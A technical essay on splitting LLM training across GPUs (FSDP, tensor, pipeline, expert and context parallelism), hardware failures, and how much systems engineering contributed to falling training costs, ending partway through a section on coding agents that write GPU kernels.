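The first two stages of ZeRO add no traffic to ordinary data parallelism, because an all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. Each GPU receives the summed gradients for its own shard and updates those weights, and then the GPUs gather the new weights instead of the gradients. In stage 3, which PyTorch calls fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a GPU holds a layer's full weights only while it uses them. It gathers them once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, which with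 the reduce-scatter makes three transfers instead of two.

These three transfers move about 6 bytes per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The sixes cancel, so the communication takes no longer than the arithmetic if:

tokens per GPU ≥ peak throughput ÷ link bandwidth

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) used servers with B300 GPUs, each with a BF16 peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s and a network link of about 100 GB/s. At those speeds, the threshold is 22,500 tokens per GPU, or about 11,000 if the GPUs reach half their peak. On 4,096 GPUs, even the lower figure implies a batch of 46 million tokens. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more, because FSDP gathers all the experts while each token uses only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so its threshold is 18 times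 as high.

Tao and colleagues measured this effect on a single server with eight GPUs and a model with 19 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active. They varied the number of microbatches, the small portions of the batch that each GPU processes one after another. When the batch grew from 131,000 to 4.2 million tokens, MFU with plain data parallelism rose from 25% to 41%, because the GPUs synchronized only once per step. With FSDP, which gathered the weights again for every microbatch, it rose only from 26% to 30%. But with 64 experts instead of 48, plain data parallelism ran out of memory, while FSDP did not. Each result comes from a single run.

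### Splitting layers and texts

Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, describe the method that NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* (2019) uses. Part of every transformer layer computes Y = GeLU(XA) and then Z = YB, where GeLU is an elementwise operation similar to ReLU. Two GPUs can split A into two sets of columns, A₁ and A₂, and B into two sets of rows, B₁ and B₂. The first GPU computes Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and then Y₁B₁, and the second does the same with A₂ and B₂. The result is the sum:

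Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂

With A split by columns, the GPUs need only one all-reduce, at the end of the MLP block. If they split A by rows, each would have only part of every sum in XA, and they would have to add the parts before applying GeLU. In the attention part of the layer, each GPU takes some of the heads. A full layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

When a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of width 8,192 is split across eight GPUs, each GPU sends about 75 GB for 8,192 tokens in BF16. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, carries up to 900 GB/s in each direction on a B200, so the transfers take at least 0.08 seconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.19 seconds. Over a 100 GB/s network, the transfers would take 0.75 seconds. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw this slowdown when they ran a 40-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism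 across two servers and reached less than 5% of peak throughput.

Tensor parallelism duplicates some operations between the matrix multiplications, such as normalization, on every GPU. Sequence parallelism saves memory by splitting the tokens for these operations across the GPUs. It replaces each all-reduce with an all-gather and a reduce-scatter, which together move no more data than the all-reduce did.

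Context parallelism splits the tokens of a long text across GPUs throughout the layer. Most operations handle each token separately, but attention needs keys and values from the whole text. In ring attention, the GPUs pass blocks of keys and values around and merge their partial outputs with the online softmax. In the Ulysses method, the GPUs swap data before attention so that each has the whole text for some of the heads, then swap back afterward.

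*HyDra* (2026) gives settings for a production job on 2,048 H800s. Texts of up to 32,000 tokens needed 8-way context parallelism, and texts of up to 256,000 tokens needed 32-way. A fixed setting has to suit the longest text, so the job also splits short texts that would fit on one GPU. Newer systems choose the number of GPUs for each text.

### Pipelines and idle time

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a set of consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage passes only its final activations to the next stage and later receives their gradients back. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this transfers 134 MB in each direction at every boundary between stages, which is small enough for the network between servers to handle.

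The difficulty is keeping every stage busy. If the batch moved through the stages as a single unit, only one stage would be working at any time. *GPipe* (2018) divides the batch into microbatches, so one stage can process the second microbatch while the next stage processes the first.

Some waiting remains. Suppose there are m microbatches, and each takes time t per stage for its forward and backward passes together. Each stage then works for mt. The last stage first has to wait for a microbatch to come through the p − 1 stages before it, and at the end it waits while the last gradients travel back through them. These waits add up to (p − 1)t, so the whole step takes (m + p − 1)t and the idle share is:

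idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 8 pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, the fraction of time each chip sits idle is 7/39, or about 18%. Using 128 microbatches would reduce it to about 5%, but if the batch size stays the same, each microbatch becomes smaller and its matrix multiplications less efficient.

GPipe runs all the forward passes before the backward passes, so it has to keep activations for all m microbatches. Most later schedules alternate between one forward and one backward pass (1F1B) after a warm-up period. The idle time is the same, but each stage stores activations for at most p microbatches.

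Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by interleaving, which gives each GPU several separate chunks of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. With v chunks per GPU, the pipeline fills and empties v times as fast. Using two chunks reduces the idle share in the example from 18% to 10% but doubles the traffic between stages. In practice, interleaving raised throughput by up to 10%.

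Pipeline parallelism can also distribute memory unevenly. In Tao and colleagues' example with four GPUs and eight microbatches, the first GPU has to store up to 11 sets of activations and the last only 5. Pairing early chunks with late ones gives every GPU 6 sets but changes the idle time and makes some transfers harder to hide. The stages should also take equal time, because the slowest one delays the rest. Tao and colleagues sometimes give the last stage one layer fewer, since it also computes the output and the loss.

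### Expert parallelism and DualPipe

Expert parallelism places a model's experts on different GPUs. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's vector travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The backward pass repeats the exchange with gradients. The traffic depends on how many experts each token uses, so adding experts to the model doesn't increase it. In the single-server test by Tao and colleagues, eight-way expert parallelism kept MFU at 42 to 44% as the number of experts grew.

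Expert parallelism becomes inefficient when some experts receive too many tokens, which overloads their GPUs and leaves others idle. Tao and colleagues ran most of their speed tests with random routing, which spreads tokens evenly. Switching to a learned router made one model about 9% slower with eight-way expert parallelism. Developers add a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but in one run this penalty fell while the imbalance grew.

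Expert parallelism across servers requires a lot of communication. DeepSeek spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and communication would have taken about as long as computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the company's DualPipe schedule, which overlaps most of this communication with computation. DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While one microbatch computes attention or runs its experts, the other sends or receives tokens.

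DualPipe also splits the backward pass into computing activation gradients, which the previous stage is waiting for, and weight gradients, which no other stage needs. A GPU can therefore compute the weight gradients later, when it would otherwise be idle. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time and a backward pass takes 2, half of it for weight gradients, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 units of idle time for a 16-stage 1F1B pipeline, 15 for a schedule that only postpones the weight gradients, and 14 for DualPipe. DualPipe's main advantage over the second schedule is that it hides communication, which these figures leave out. However, each GPU must store two copies of its share of the parameters.

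DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. NVLink, which connected GPUs within a server, ran at 160 GB/s, about three times as fast as the 50 GB/s InfiniBand network between servers. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Each token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then carried it to the GPUs holding those experts. Even so, communication occupied 20 SMs on each GPU.

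Overlapping communication with computation does not always help. Tao and colleagues found that simultaneous transfers slowed the experts' matrix multiplications by 23 to 27%. Overlapping the two was still faster than running them in sequence in that test, but a full schedule that overlapped them in four waves was slower than one without overlap. Another schedule raised throughput by 1%, although perfect overlap would have raised it by about 15%.

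### Choosing a layout

Engineers try to put the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links. A typical order of decisions is:

1. Start with data parallelism and divide the optimizer's data among the GPUs (ZeRO stage 1). If the model still doesn't fit but each GPU processes enough tokens, use FSDP.
2. Otherwise, use tensor parallelism within a server or, for a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism.
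3. Add pipeline stages across servers until each GPU's part of the model fits.
4. Add context parallelism if the texts are too long.
5. Use the remaining GPUs for more copies of the model, which exchange gradients only once per step.
6. Recompute activations if memory is still short, or use any spare memory for larger microbatches.

Narayanan and colleagues found that poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve throughput. Their own layouts were 70% faster than ZeRO stage 3 for models with 175 and 530 billion parameters, because they sent less data between servers. Choosing the best microbatch size could raise throughput by 15%.

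How a training run is split also depends on the distance between chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster where messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of a model inside one building, and only the gradient exchange between copies crosses buildings.

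One of the layouts that Tao and colleagues tested shows how the pieces fit together. The model has 1.2 trillion parameters, 58 billion of them active, and 128 experts per mixture-of-experts layer. It ran on 512 B300s in 64 servers:

- The layers form 8 pipeline stages.
- Within a stage, the eight GPUs of a server divide the experts, so each GPU holds 16 experts per layer.
- Eight servers, one for each stage, hold one complete copy of the experts, and the cluster holds eight copies.

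The published totals imply that the experts contain about 1,178 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 22 billion. Each GPU holds 1/64 of the experts and 1/8 of the rest, or about 21 billion parameters. At 18 bytes each, these would take up 380 GB. Dividing the master weights and running averages among the copies reduces this to about 155 GB, which fits in a B300's roughly 280 GB of memory. This still left too little memory for activations, so the GPUs recomputed them layer by layer. In a smaller test, recomputation lowered peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth.

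Each step used 8,192 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 128 sequences for each of the 64 GPUs in a stage. With one sequence per microbatch, a simple pipeline would be idle 5% of the time, and one with two interleaved chunks would be idle 2.7% of the time. Token exchanges between experts stayed on NVLink, while activations and gradients crossed the network. Each GPU reached 858 TFLOP/s in this speed test, which used random routing and so didn't need a trained model's weights.

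### Moving training to AMD chips

The best layout also depends on the chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted its recommendation models, which choose posts and ads, to train on AMD's MI350X as well as NVIDIA's B200.

| | MI350X | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Dense BF16 peak | 2.3 PFLOP/s | 2.25 PFLOP/s |
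| Link speed to other GPUs in the server | 538 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power limit at Meta | 1,000 W | 750 W |

AMD's tools translate most CUDA code automatically, but the result is often slow. AMD GPUs run threads in groups of 64, for example, while many NVIDIA kernels are written for groups of 32.

The larger memory let Meta use bigger batches, recompute fewer activations and divide models among fewer GPUs. On a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the MI350X processed 96 examples per second without recomputation, while the B200, which had to recompute activations, processed 72. For one ranking model, such changes made training 1.26 times as fast as the directly translated version, and better kernels brought the total speedup to 1.5 times.

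Across ten production models, with equal GPU counts and batch sizes, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, ranging from 82% to 130%. Meta runs its B200s at 750 W instead of the usual 1,000 W, so the comparison may not hold elsewhere. Matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, partly because it has to emulate one of NVIDIA's number formats.

Zhang and colleagues say that Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but they give no measurements. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes ZAYA1, a language model trained on 12 trillion tokens using the older MI300X.

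### Failures, slow machines and congestion

If one GPU fails, all the GPUs training in step with it have to wait. Engineers normally replace the faulty server and restart the whole job from the last checkpoint. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. More than 90% of the time still went to useful training.

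Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. This may be pessimistic, since Meta measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes.

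The solution restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU. The other copies keep training, and the recovering copy contributes a gradient of zero while it fetches the current weights from them. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this shortened the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise useful time to 80%. Experiments with 256 GPUs found no significant effect on the final model.

A slow GPU is harder to find than a failed one, because it slows down all the others. It is usually the one that spends the least time in communication, since it starts communicating last, when the others are already waiting. If a job hangs completely, Meta's software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others. It identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

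Network congestion slows transfers even when every GPU starts them on time. The risk is greatest on shared links. In Meta's cluster, the links between zones of a data centre have less than half the capacity that the GPUs could use. Broken network equipment can also stop a run. It was the most common hardware cause of the training failures examined in *L4* (2025), but switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000 GPUs, compared with 23% for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

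The most troublesome faults produce wrong numbers without an error message. The usual signs are a jump in the loss or the gradients, or a NaN (not a number) result. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta now looks for it by repeating calculations and comparing the results of GPUs in the same server.

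Software bugs can cause similar damage. Tao and colleagues found one in which a microbatch overwrote data still needed for another microbatch's backward pass. The loss could look normal even though the gradients were wrong.

### Models that had to be split

At 16 bytes per parameter, a B200 can hold the training state of a model with at most 11 billion parameters, and only if no room is left for activations. At the same rate, the training state takes up 6.5 TB for Llama 3 405B, 10.7 TB for DeepSeek-V3 and 45 TB for Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 would need the memory of about 250 B200s. Developers can move some of this data to a server's ordinary memory, but Rajbhandari and colleagues note that the transfers can then take up to half of the training time.

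Training a large model on a single GPU would take too long even if the model fit in memory. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one B200, but at 40% MFU it would need about 25 years to process 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would take more than a century. In practice, developers had to split the work to train any of these models, but they had some choice of method. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained without tensor parallelism.

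## Measuring how much of AI progress this work supplied

Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026. Better chips, learning algorithms and training data account for most of this 600-fold fall. Systems engineering probably supplied between a seventh and a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale, although too little is known about the 2019 run to rule out a much smaller or larger share. This estimate also depends on how much of the gain from shorter number formats is credited to systems engineering, and it leaves out models that nobody could have trained without this work.

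### Splitting progress into factors

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance depends on how much throughput a dollar buys, how much of that throughput the run uses, and how many FLOPs the model needs. Improvements in the three multiply:

progress per dollar = peak throughput per dollar × MFU × algorithmic efficiency per FLOP

Each term is the ratio of the new value to the old one. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs fewer FLOPs to perform equally well, so it includes gains from better data, model designs and optimizers. Faster kernels and better parallelism mostly raise MFU.

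Suppose new chips offer twice the throughput per dollar, MFU rises from 30% to 45%, and a new training method halves the FLOPs needed. Together, these gains multiply progress per dollar by 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the total is its logarithm divided by ln 6. The MFU gain's share is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 6, or about 23%, and the other two factors account for about 39% each.

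### What FLOP counts leave out

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress covers only the last of these factors. Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models in 2024 and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient per FLOP between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the changes reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate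 gains.

However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and credited the transformer with a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,400, which is much closer to Ho and colleagues' figure. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

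None of these numbers includes faster kernels. FlashAttention performs slightly more FLOPs than standard attention, so a FLOP count shows no gain from it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured how much a FLOP count can leave out. They trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps, then added one improvement at a time and counted the steps each new version needed to match the original's final loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two step counts.

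| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps activations in a stable range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of the tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |

FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain of 1.06 is probably noise, because it computes the same function as standard attention. But FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, speedups of about 1.3x and 1.5x. It had the lowest compute-equivalent gain of the three changes, yet for the larger model it cut training time by a larger percentage than either of the other two cut the number of training steps.

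Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also measures software progress by the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Its best guess is that this compute falls by a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That estimate includes improvements in data and post-training. Faster kernels don't count towards this figure either, because their benefit shows up as more training compute.

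### Shorter formats and double counting

Gains from low precision are usually counted as hardware progress, because a chip's peak throughput depends on the number format. Between the V100 and the B200, the dense 16-bit peak rose by a factor of 18. The B200's FP4 peak is 72 times the V100's 16-bit peak. An index that always used the fastest format would show a 72-fold increase, with the shorter format accounting for about a third of that increase on a log scale.

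Real training runs gain much less than that, and the shortfall shows up as lower MFU. Suppose a run on B200s has an MFU of 40% in BF16 and becomes 1.5 times as fast in FP4. Measured against the FP4 peak, the hardware factor is 4 and MFU falls to 15%, so the engineers who made 4-bit training work seem to have made the run less efficient. If the BF16 peak remains the baseline, the hardware factor stays at 1 and the whole 1.5 counts as systems engineering. Neither method is quite right, since the speedup needed both the FP4 tensor cores and a training recipe that could use them.

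Mixing the two versions counts the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives two examples of how this could happen inside an AI company.

In the first case, a company training at 60% utilization buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster cut utilization to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But if it had doubled its number of chips, multiplying that gain by the doubled compute would give a threefold increase in useful throughput, when the actual increase was twofold. Byrnes would count the repair as part of the growth in compute, because utilization ended up where it started.

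In the second example, a company buys chips that support a shorter number format, and its staff adapt the training code to use it. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The staff may call this algorithmic progress, while an outsider who tracks peak throughput per dollar calls it better hardware. Multiplying their two estimates would count the same gain twice, giving 1.69 instead of 1.3.

### Utilization since 2019

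If systems engineering had steadily improved how efficiently training uses the hardware, MFU should have risen. The table gives MFU for well-documented runs and speed tests, all measured against the 16-bit peak.

| Run | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 20% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
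| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800s | 33% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |
| Tao and colleagues' 1.2-trillion-parameter model | 2026 | 512 B300s | 38% |

Without GPT-3, the figures vary by less than a factor of two and show no clear trend. Including GPT-3 widens the range to a factor of 2.8. Its MFU comes from the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs it needed and the 14.8 days it would have taken on 10,000 V100s. Megatron-LM looks better than it should in this comparison because its 30% is for a single GPU that didn't have to communicate with any others.

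Useful throughput per chip has risen 35-fold, from about 25 TFLOP/s on each V100 in GPT-3's training to the 858 TFLOP/s that Tao and colleagues got from each B300. Higher peak throughput accounts for a factor of 18 and higher model FLOP utilization (MFU) for slightly less than 2, so MFU contributed 19% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the comparison starts from Megatron-LM instead of GPT-3, MFU's share is only 8%.

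Keeping utilization steady can still take a lot of work. The rewrites of FlashAttention for the H100 and the B200, for example, only brought attention back to about the share of peak throughput that FlashAttention-2 had reached on the A100. Larger clusters also lower utilization unless engineers compensate.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how engineering can be absorbed in this way. Sanderson and colleagues note that it took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, one-eleventh of the 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. But DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion parameters per token, and its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 11.5 times fewer than Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ or so. The smaller number of FLOPs therefore explains the whole saving in GPU-hours.

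The DeepSeek and Llama runs both averaged about 330 to 340 TFLOP/s per chip over all their GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained in FP8 and overlapped most of its communication with computation, which should have made each chip faster. But its chips had slower links than Llama's, and its mixture-of-experts design needed much more communication. The engineering probably made up for these disadvantages. The accounts attribute the saving to the model's design, but the design would have saved much less with poor engineering.

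### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it easier to see where efficiency gains come from because the hardware stays the same and contestants publish their code. They compete to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset in the least time, using eight H100s. The starting point in 2024 took 45 minutes. By May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, a 33-fold speedup, as djdumpling (2026) reports in *modded nanoGPT WR*.

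Almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer FLOPs. Based on rough estimates of the FLOPs in each record run, everything else, including faster kernels and lower precision, contributed a factor of only about 1.1, or 3% of the total speedup on a log scale.

This is hard to reconcile with the individual records. According to *modded nanogpt*, the contest's record list, spreading the optimizer's extra calculations across the GPUs cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Upgrading to a new version of PyTorch in October 2024 then cut it to 12.0 minutes, a gain of 9%, which is nearly as large as the factor of 1.1 for the whole two years. BF16 activations later reduced the time from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. The gains from these three changes alone multiply to a factor of 1.33.

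*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) roughly estimates the time saved by each of 16 further changes made in 2025. The six engineering changes saved 9 of the total 28 seconds. FlashAttention-3 saved 3 seconds, and loading data in the background saved 1.5. Changing the number of small scaling parameters from 64 to 56 or 72 saved another 1.5 seconds, for reasons nobody fully understood. With these changes, the identifiable engineering gains come to about 1.4.

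Both figures can be right because 1.1 is a net figure. It compares the total fall in time with the total fall in FLOPs, so any change that lowers utilization, as many FLOP-saving changes do, counts against the engineering gains.

In the May 2026 record, for example, djdumpling and two classmates made a small change to attention that let the model reach the target loss in 1,450 steps instead of 1,480. On their test machine, with eight H200s, running 30 fewer steps without the change saved 1.64 seconds but missed the target. With the change, the run hit the target but saved only 0.55 seconds, because a few added elementwise operations, which add hardly any FLOPs, used up two-thirds of the time saved. The run needed 2% fewer FLOPs but was only 0.7% faster.

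The contest's rules also make FLOPs and time fall together, because a method that saves FLOPs but runs slowly never becomes a record. djdumpling's group tried using shorter texts early in training, which should have saved about 3 seconds. But PyTorch had to compile new kernels each time the length changed, and with three stages the compiling took longer than the method saved.

The factor of 1.1 is therefore weak evidence that systems engineering matters little. A 10% error in the estimated FLOPs would erase the gain, and a 20% error in the other direction would triple it. The contest also began with code that already had fused kernels and FlashAttention, so it did not measure the largest improvements to attention. And the model fits on one GPU, so the contest provides little evidence about methods for splitting larger models.

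### The cost of training GPT-2

GPT-2 allows a comparison over a longer period. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, describes training a model that slightly outperforms the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Training it with the program nanochat took about three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. In 2019, OpenAI used 32 TPU v3s for a week, at $8 an hour each. Karpathy attributes the lower cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed.

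Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

Byrnes offers these numbers only as a plausibility check. The hardware factor comes from a measured trend, but the others are guesses that multiply to the right total.

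The accounting identity gives a more direct estimate. Nanochat's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ training FLOPs and a training time of 10,949 seconds. The eight H100s therefore averaged 494 TFLOP/s each, an MFU of 50%.

OpenAI never published the number of tokens it used to train GPT-2, but a common estimate is 100 billion. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Each of the 32 TPUs had a peak of about 420 TFLOP/s, so together they could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in a week. This implies a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 11%.

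| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (2026) | Improvement | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak TFLOP/s for $1 an hour | 52.5 | 330 | 6.3 | 29% |
| MFU | 11% | 50% | 4.5 | 24% |
| Training FLOPs | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 | 48% |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 589 | |

On these figures, systems engineering supplied a factor of about 4.5, well above Byrnes's 2.5. The result depends heavily on how many tokens GPT-2 was trained on. If it used 300 billion, its MFU was 33% and utilization improved by a factor of only 1.5, or 6% of the total gain on a log scale. If it used 33 billion, the factor was nearly 14, or 41%. Byrnes's 2.5 would correspond to about 180 billion tokens. An error in the token count doesn't change the total gain, because a smaller gain from utilization means a larger one from algorithms and data.

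Some of the rise in MFU also came indirectly from better hardware. The whole nanochat run fits in one server, so its GPUs never had to wait for a slower network between servers. OpenAI needed many more chips because each was much slower.

The choice of peak throughput is another source of error. In 2024, Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. The original training cost in 2019 was $50,000, at the upper end of the usual estimates. Dividing that by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOPs gives $1,667, about 2.5 times the actual cost, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for better utilization. But the factor of 10 relies on an H100 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which applies only to sparse matrices. With the dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the hardware factor falls to about 5.5, and the factor left for utilization rises to 4.5.

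Precision hardly affects either comparison, because the peak figures for the TPUs and the H100s are both for 16-bit arithmetic. Karpathy switched nanochat to FP8 in February 2026, and the training time fell from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. But that run also used a larger model trained on less data per parameter, so the 4% saving can't be attributed to FP8 alone.

Precision would matter more if the same kind of run moved to 4 bits. If that cut the run's cost by a factor of 1.5, about the speedup that *Quartet II* reported for a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the total improvement since 2019 would be about 880-fold. Systems engineering's share would be 14 to 22% if the gain from the shorter format were counted as hardware progress, or 19 to 28% if it were counted as systems engineering. Each range depends on whether systems engineering's other gains came to a factor of 2.5 or 4.5.

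### Amodei's estimate of yearly progress

Some insiders describe much faster progress. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that new ideas were making training about four times as efficient each year, counting both changes to the model and better ways of running it on given hardware. It is not entirely clear whether this figure also includes better chips, because the passage contrasts it with a 2020 estimate, a factor of 1.68 per year, that left out both efficiency and hardware.

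A factor of four each year would compound to about 16,000 over seven years. Even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's claim implies a factor of at least 3,000, and can't find enough inventions to explain it. Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, excluding the transformer and the correction to the balance of model size and data. Better data and methods that made long contexts practical could explain some of the rest. Byrnes suspects that much of the remainder is double counting like that in the two examples above.

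The GPT-2 comparison supports part of this argument. A factor of 2.5 to 4.5 over seven years is 1.14 to 1.24 per year, or 9 to 16% of Amodei's figure on a logarithmic scale. Systems engineering could have given a company a much larger gain in a single year, especially if its earlier code was poor. Byrnes thinks optimization can improve efficiency by a factor of 20 over a hasty first version and perhaps 3 over one that engineers have worked on for months. But such gains can't repeat every year on the same chips, because utilization can't exceed 100%.

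Amodei may still be right about the total. He has seen results that Anthropic doesn't publish, while Byrnes says he has never trained a large language model. But if Amodei is right, most of the total must come from something other than systems engineering.

Better data probably accounts for most of the progress in pretraining efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training recipes and datasets of different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens, so faster kernels could not have affected either figure.

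### Gains that look like spending

Patel and Han argue that work on models and kernels still mattered, and that much of its value lay in making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication takes too long. FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts models helped to reduce these problems, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

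Byrnes and Patel and Han address different questions from the accounting identity, which measures how much more efficient training became relative to the hardware. For large runs, that gain was small, because MFU has stayed between about 30 and 55% for most of the period. If engineers had stopped adapting their code after 2019, however, utilization would have fallen with each new chip and each larger cluster, and the largest models would not have fit in memory. Compared with that scenario, systems engineering contributed far more than a quarter, but no experiment has measured how much.

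The two kinds of progress also depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. They measured a factor of between 8 and 29 at the scale of their experiments and extrapolated a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The factor of 352 applies only to runs about as large as those of 2023. Developers could carry out such runs only because they had learned to split them across many chips. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to algorithms therefore required systems engineering first.

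Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 per year. Much of this growth depended on both the chips and the software that let them train a single model together, although accounts of AI progress normally attribute it to buying more and better chips.

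## Using coding agents to write kernels

Kernel writing suits coding agents because a computer can check the result quickly. An agent starts from a slow program that gives the right answer, and its kernel has to give the same answer in less time. Compiling, testing and timing a candidate takes seconds to minutes on a single GPU, whereas comparing recipes for 4-bit training requires long training runs. Random numbers work as test inputs, so agents don't need a trained model's weights.

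By late 2026, agents had written kernels that beat expert-written libraries on many operations, including the forward and backward passes of attention. Results still vary widely between models, operations and chips.

### The optimization loop

Most systems use a similar loop. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe the version that NVIDIA uses to test agents on the B200:

1. The agent receives a specification. It consists of a short PyTorch program that defines the operation, the number formats, and usually about 16 input sizes that the kernel must handle.
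2. The agent writes a candidate kernel.
3. It compiles the candidate and fixes any errors.
4. A test program runs the candidate and the PyTorch version on the same random inputs. Their outputs may differ only by a small tolerance, which allows for rounding.
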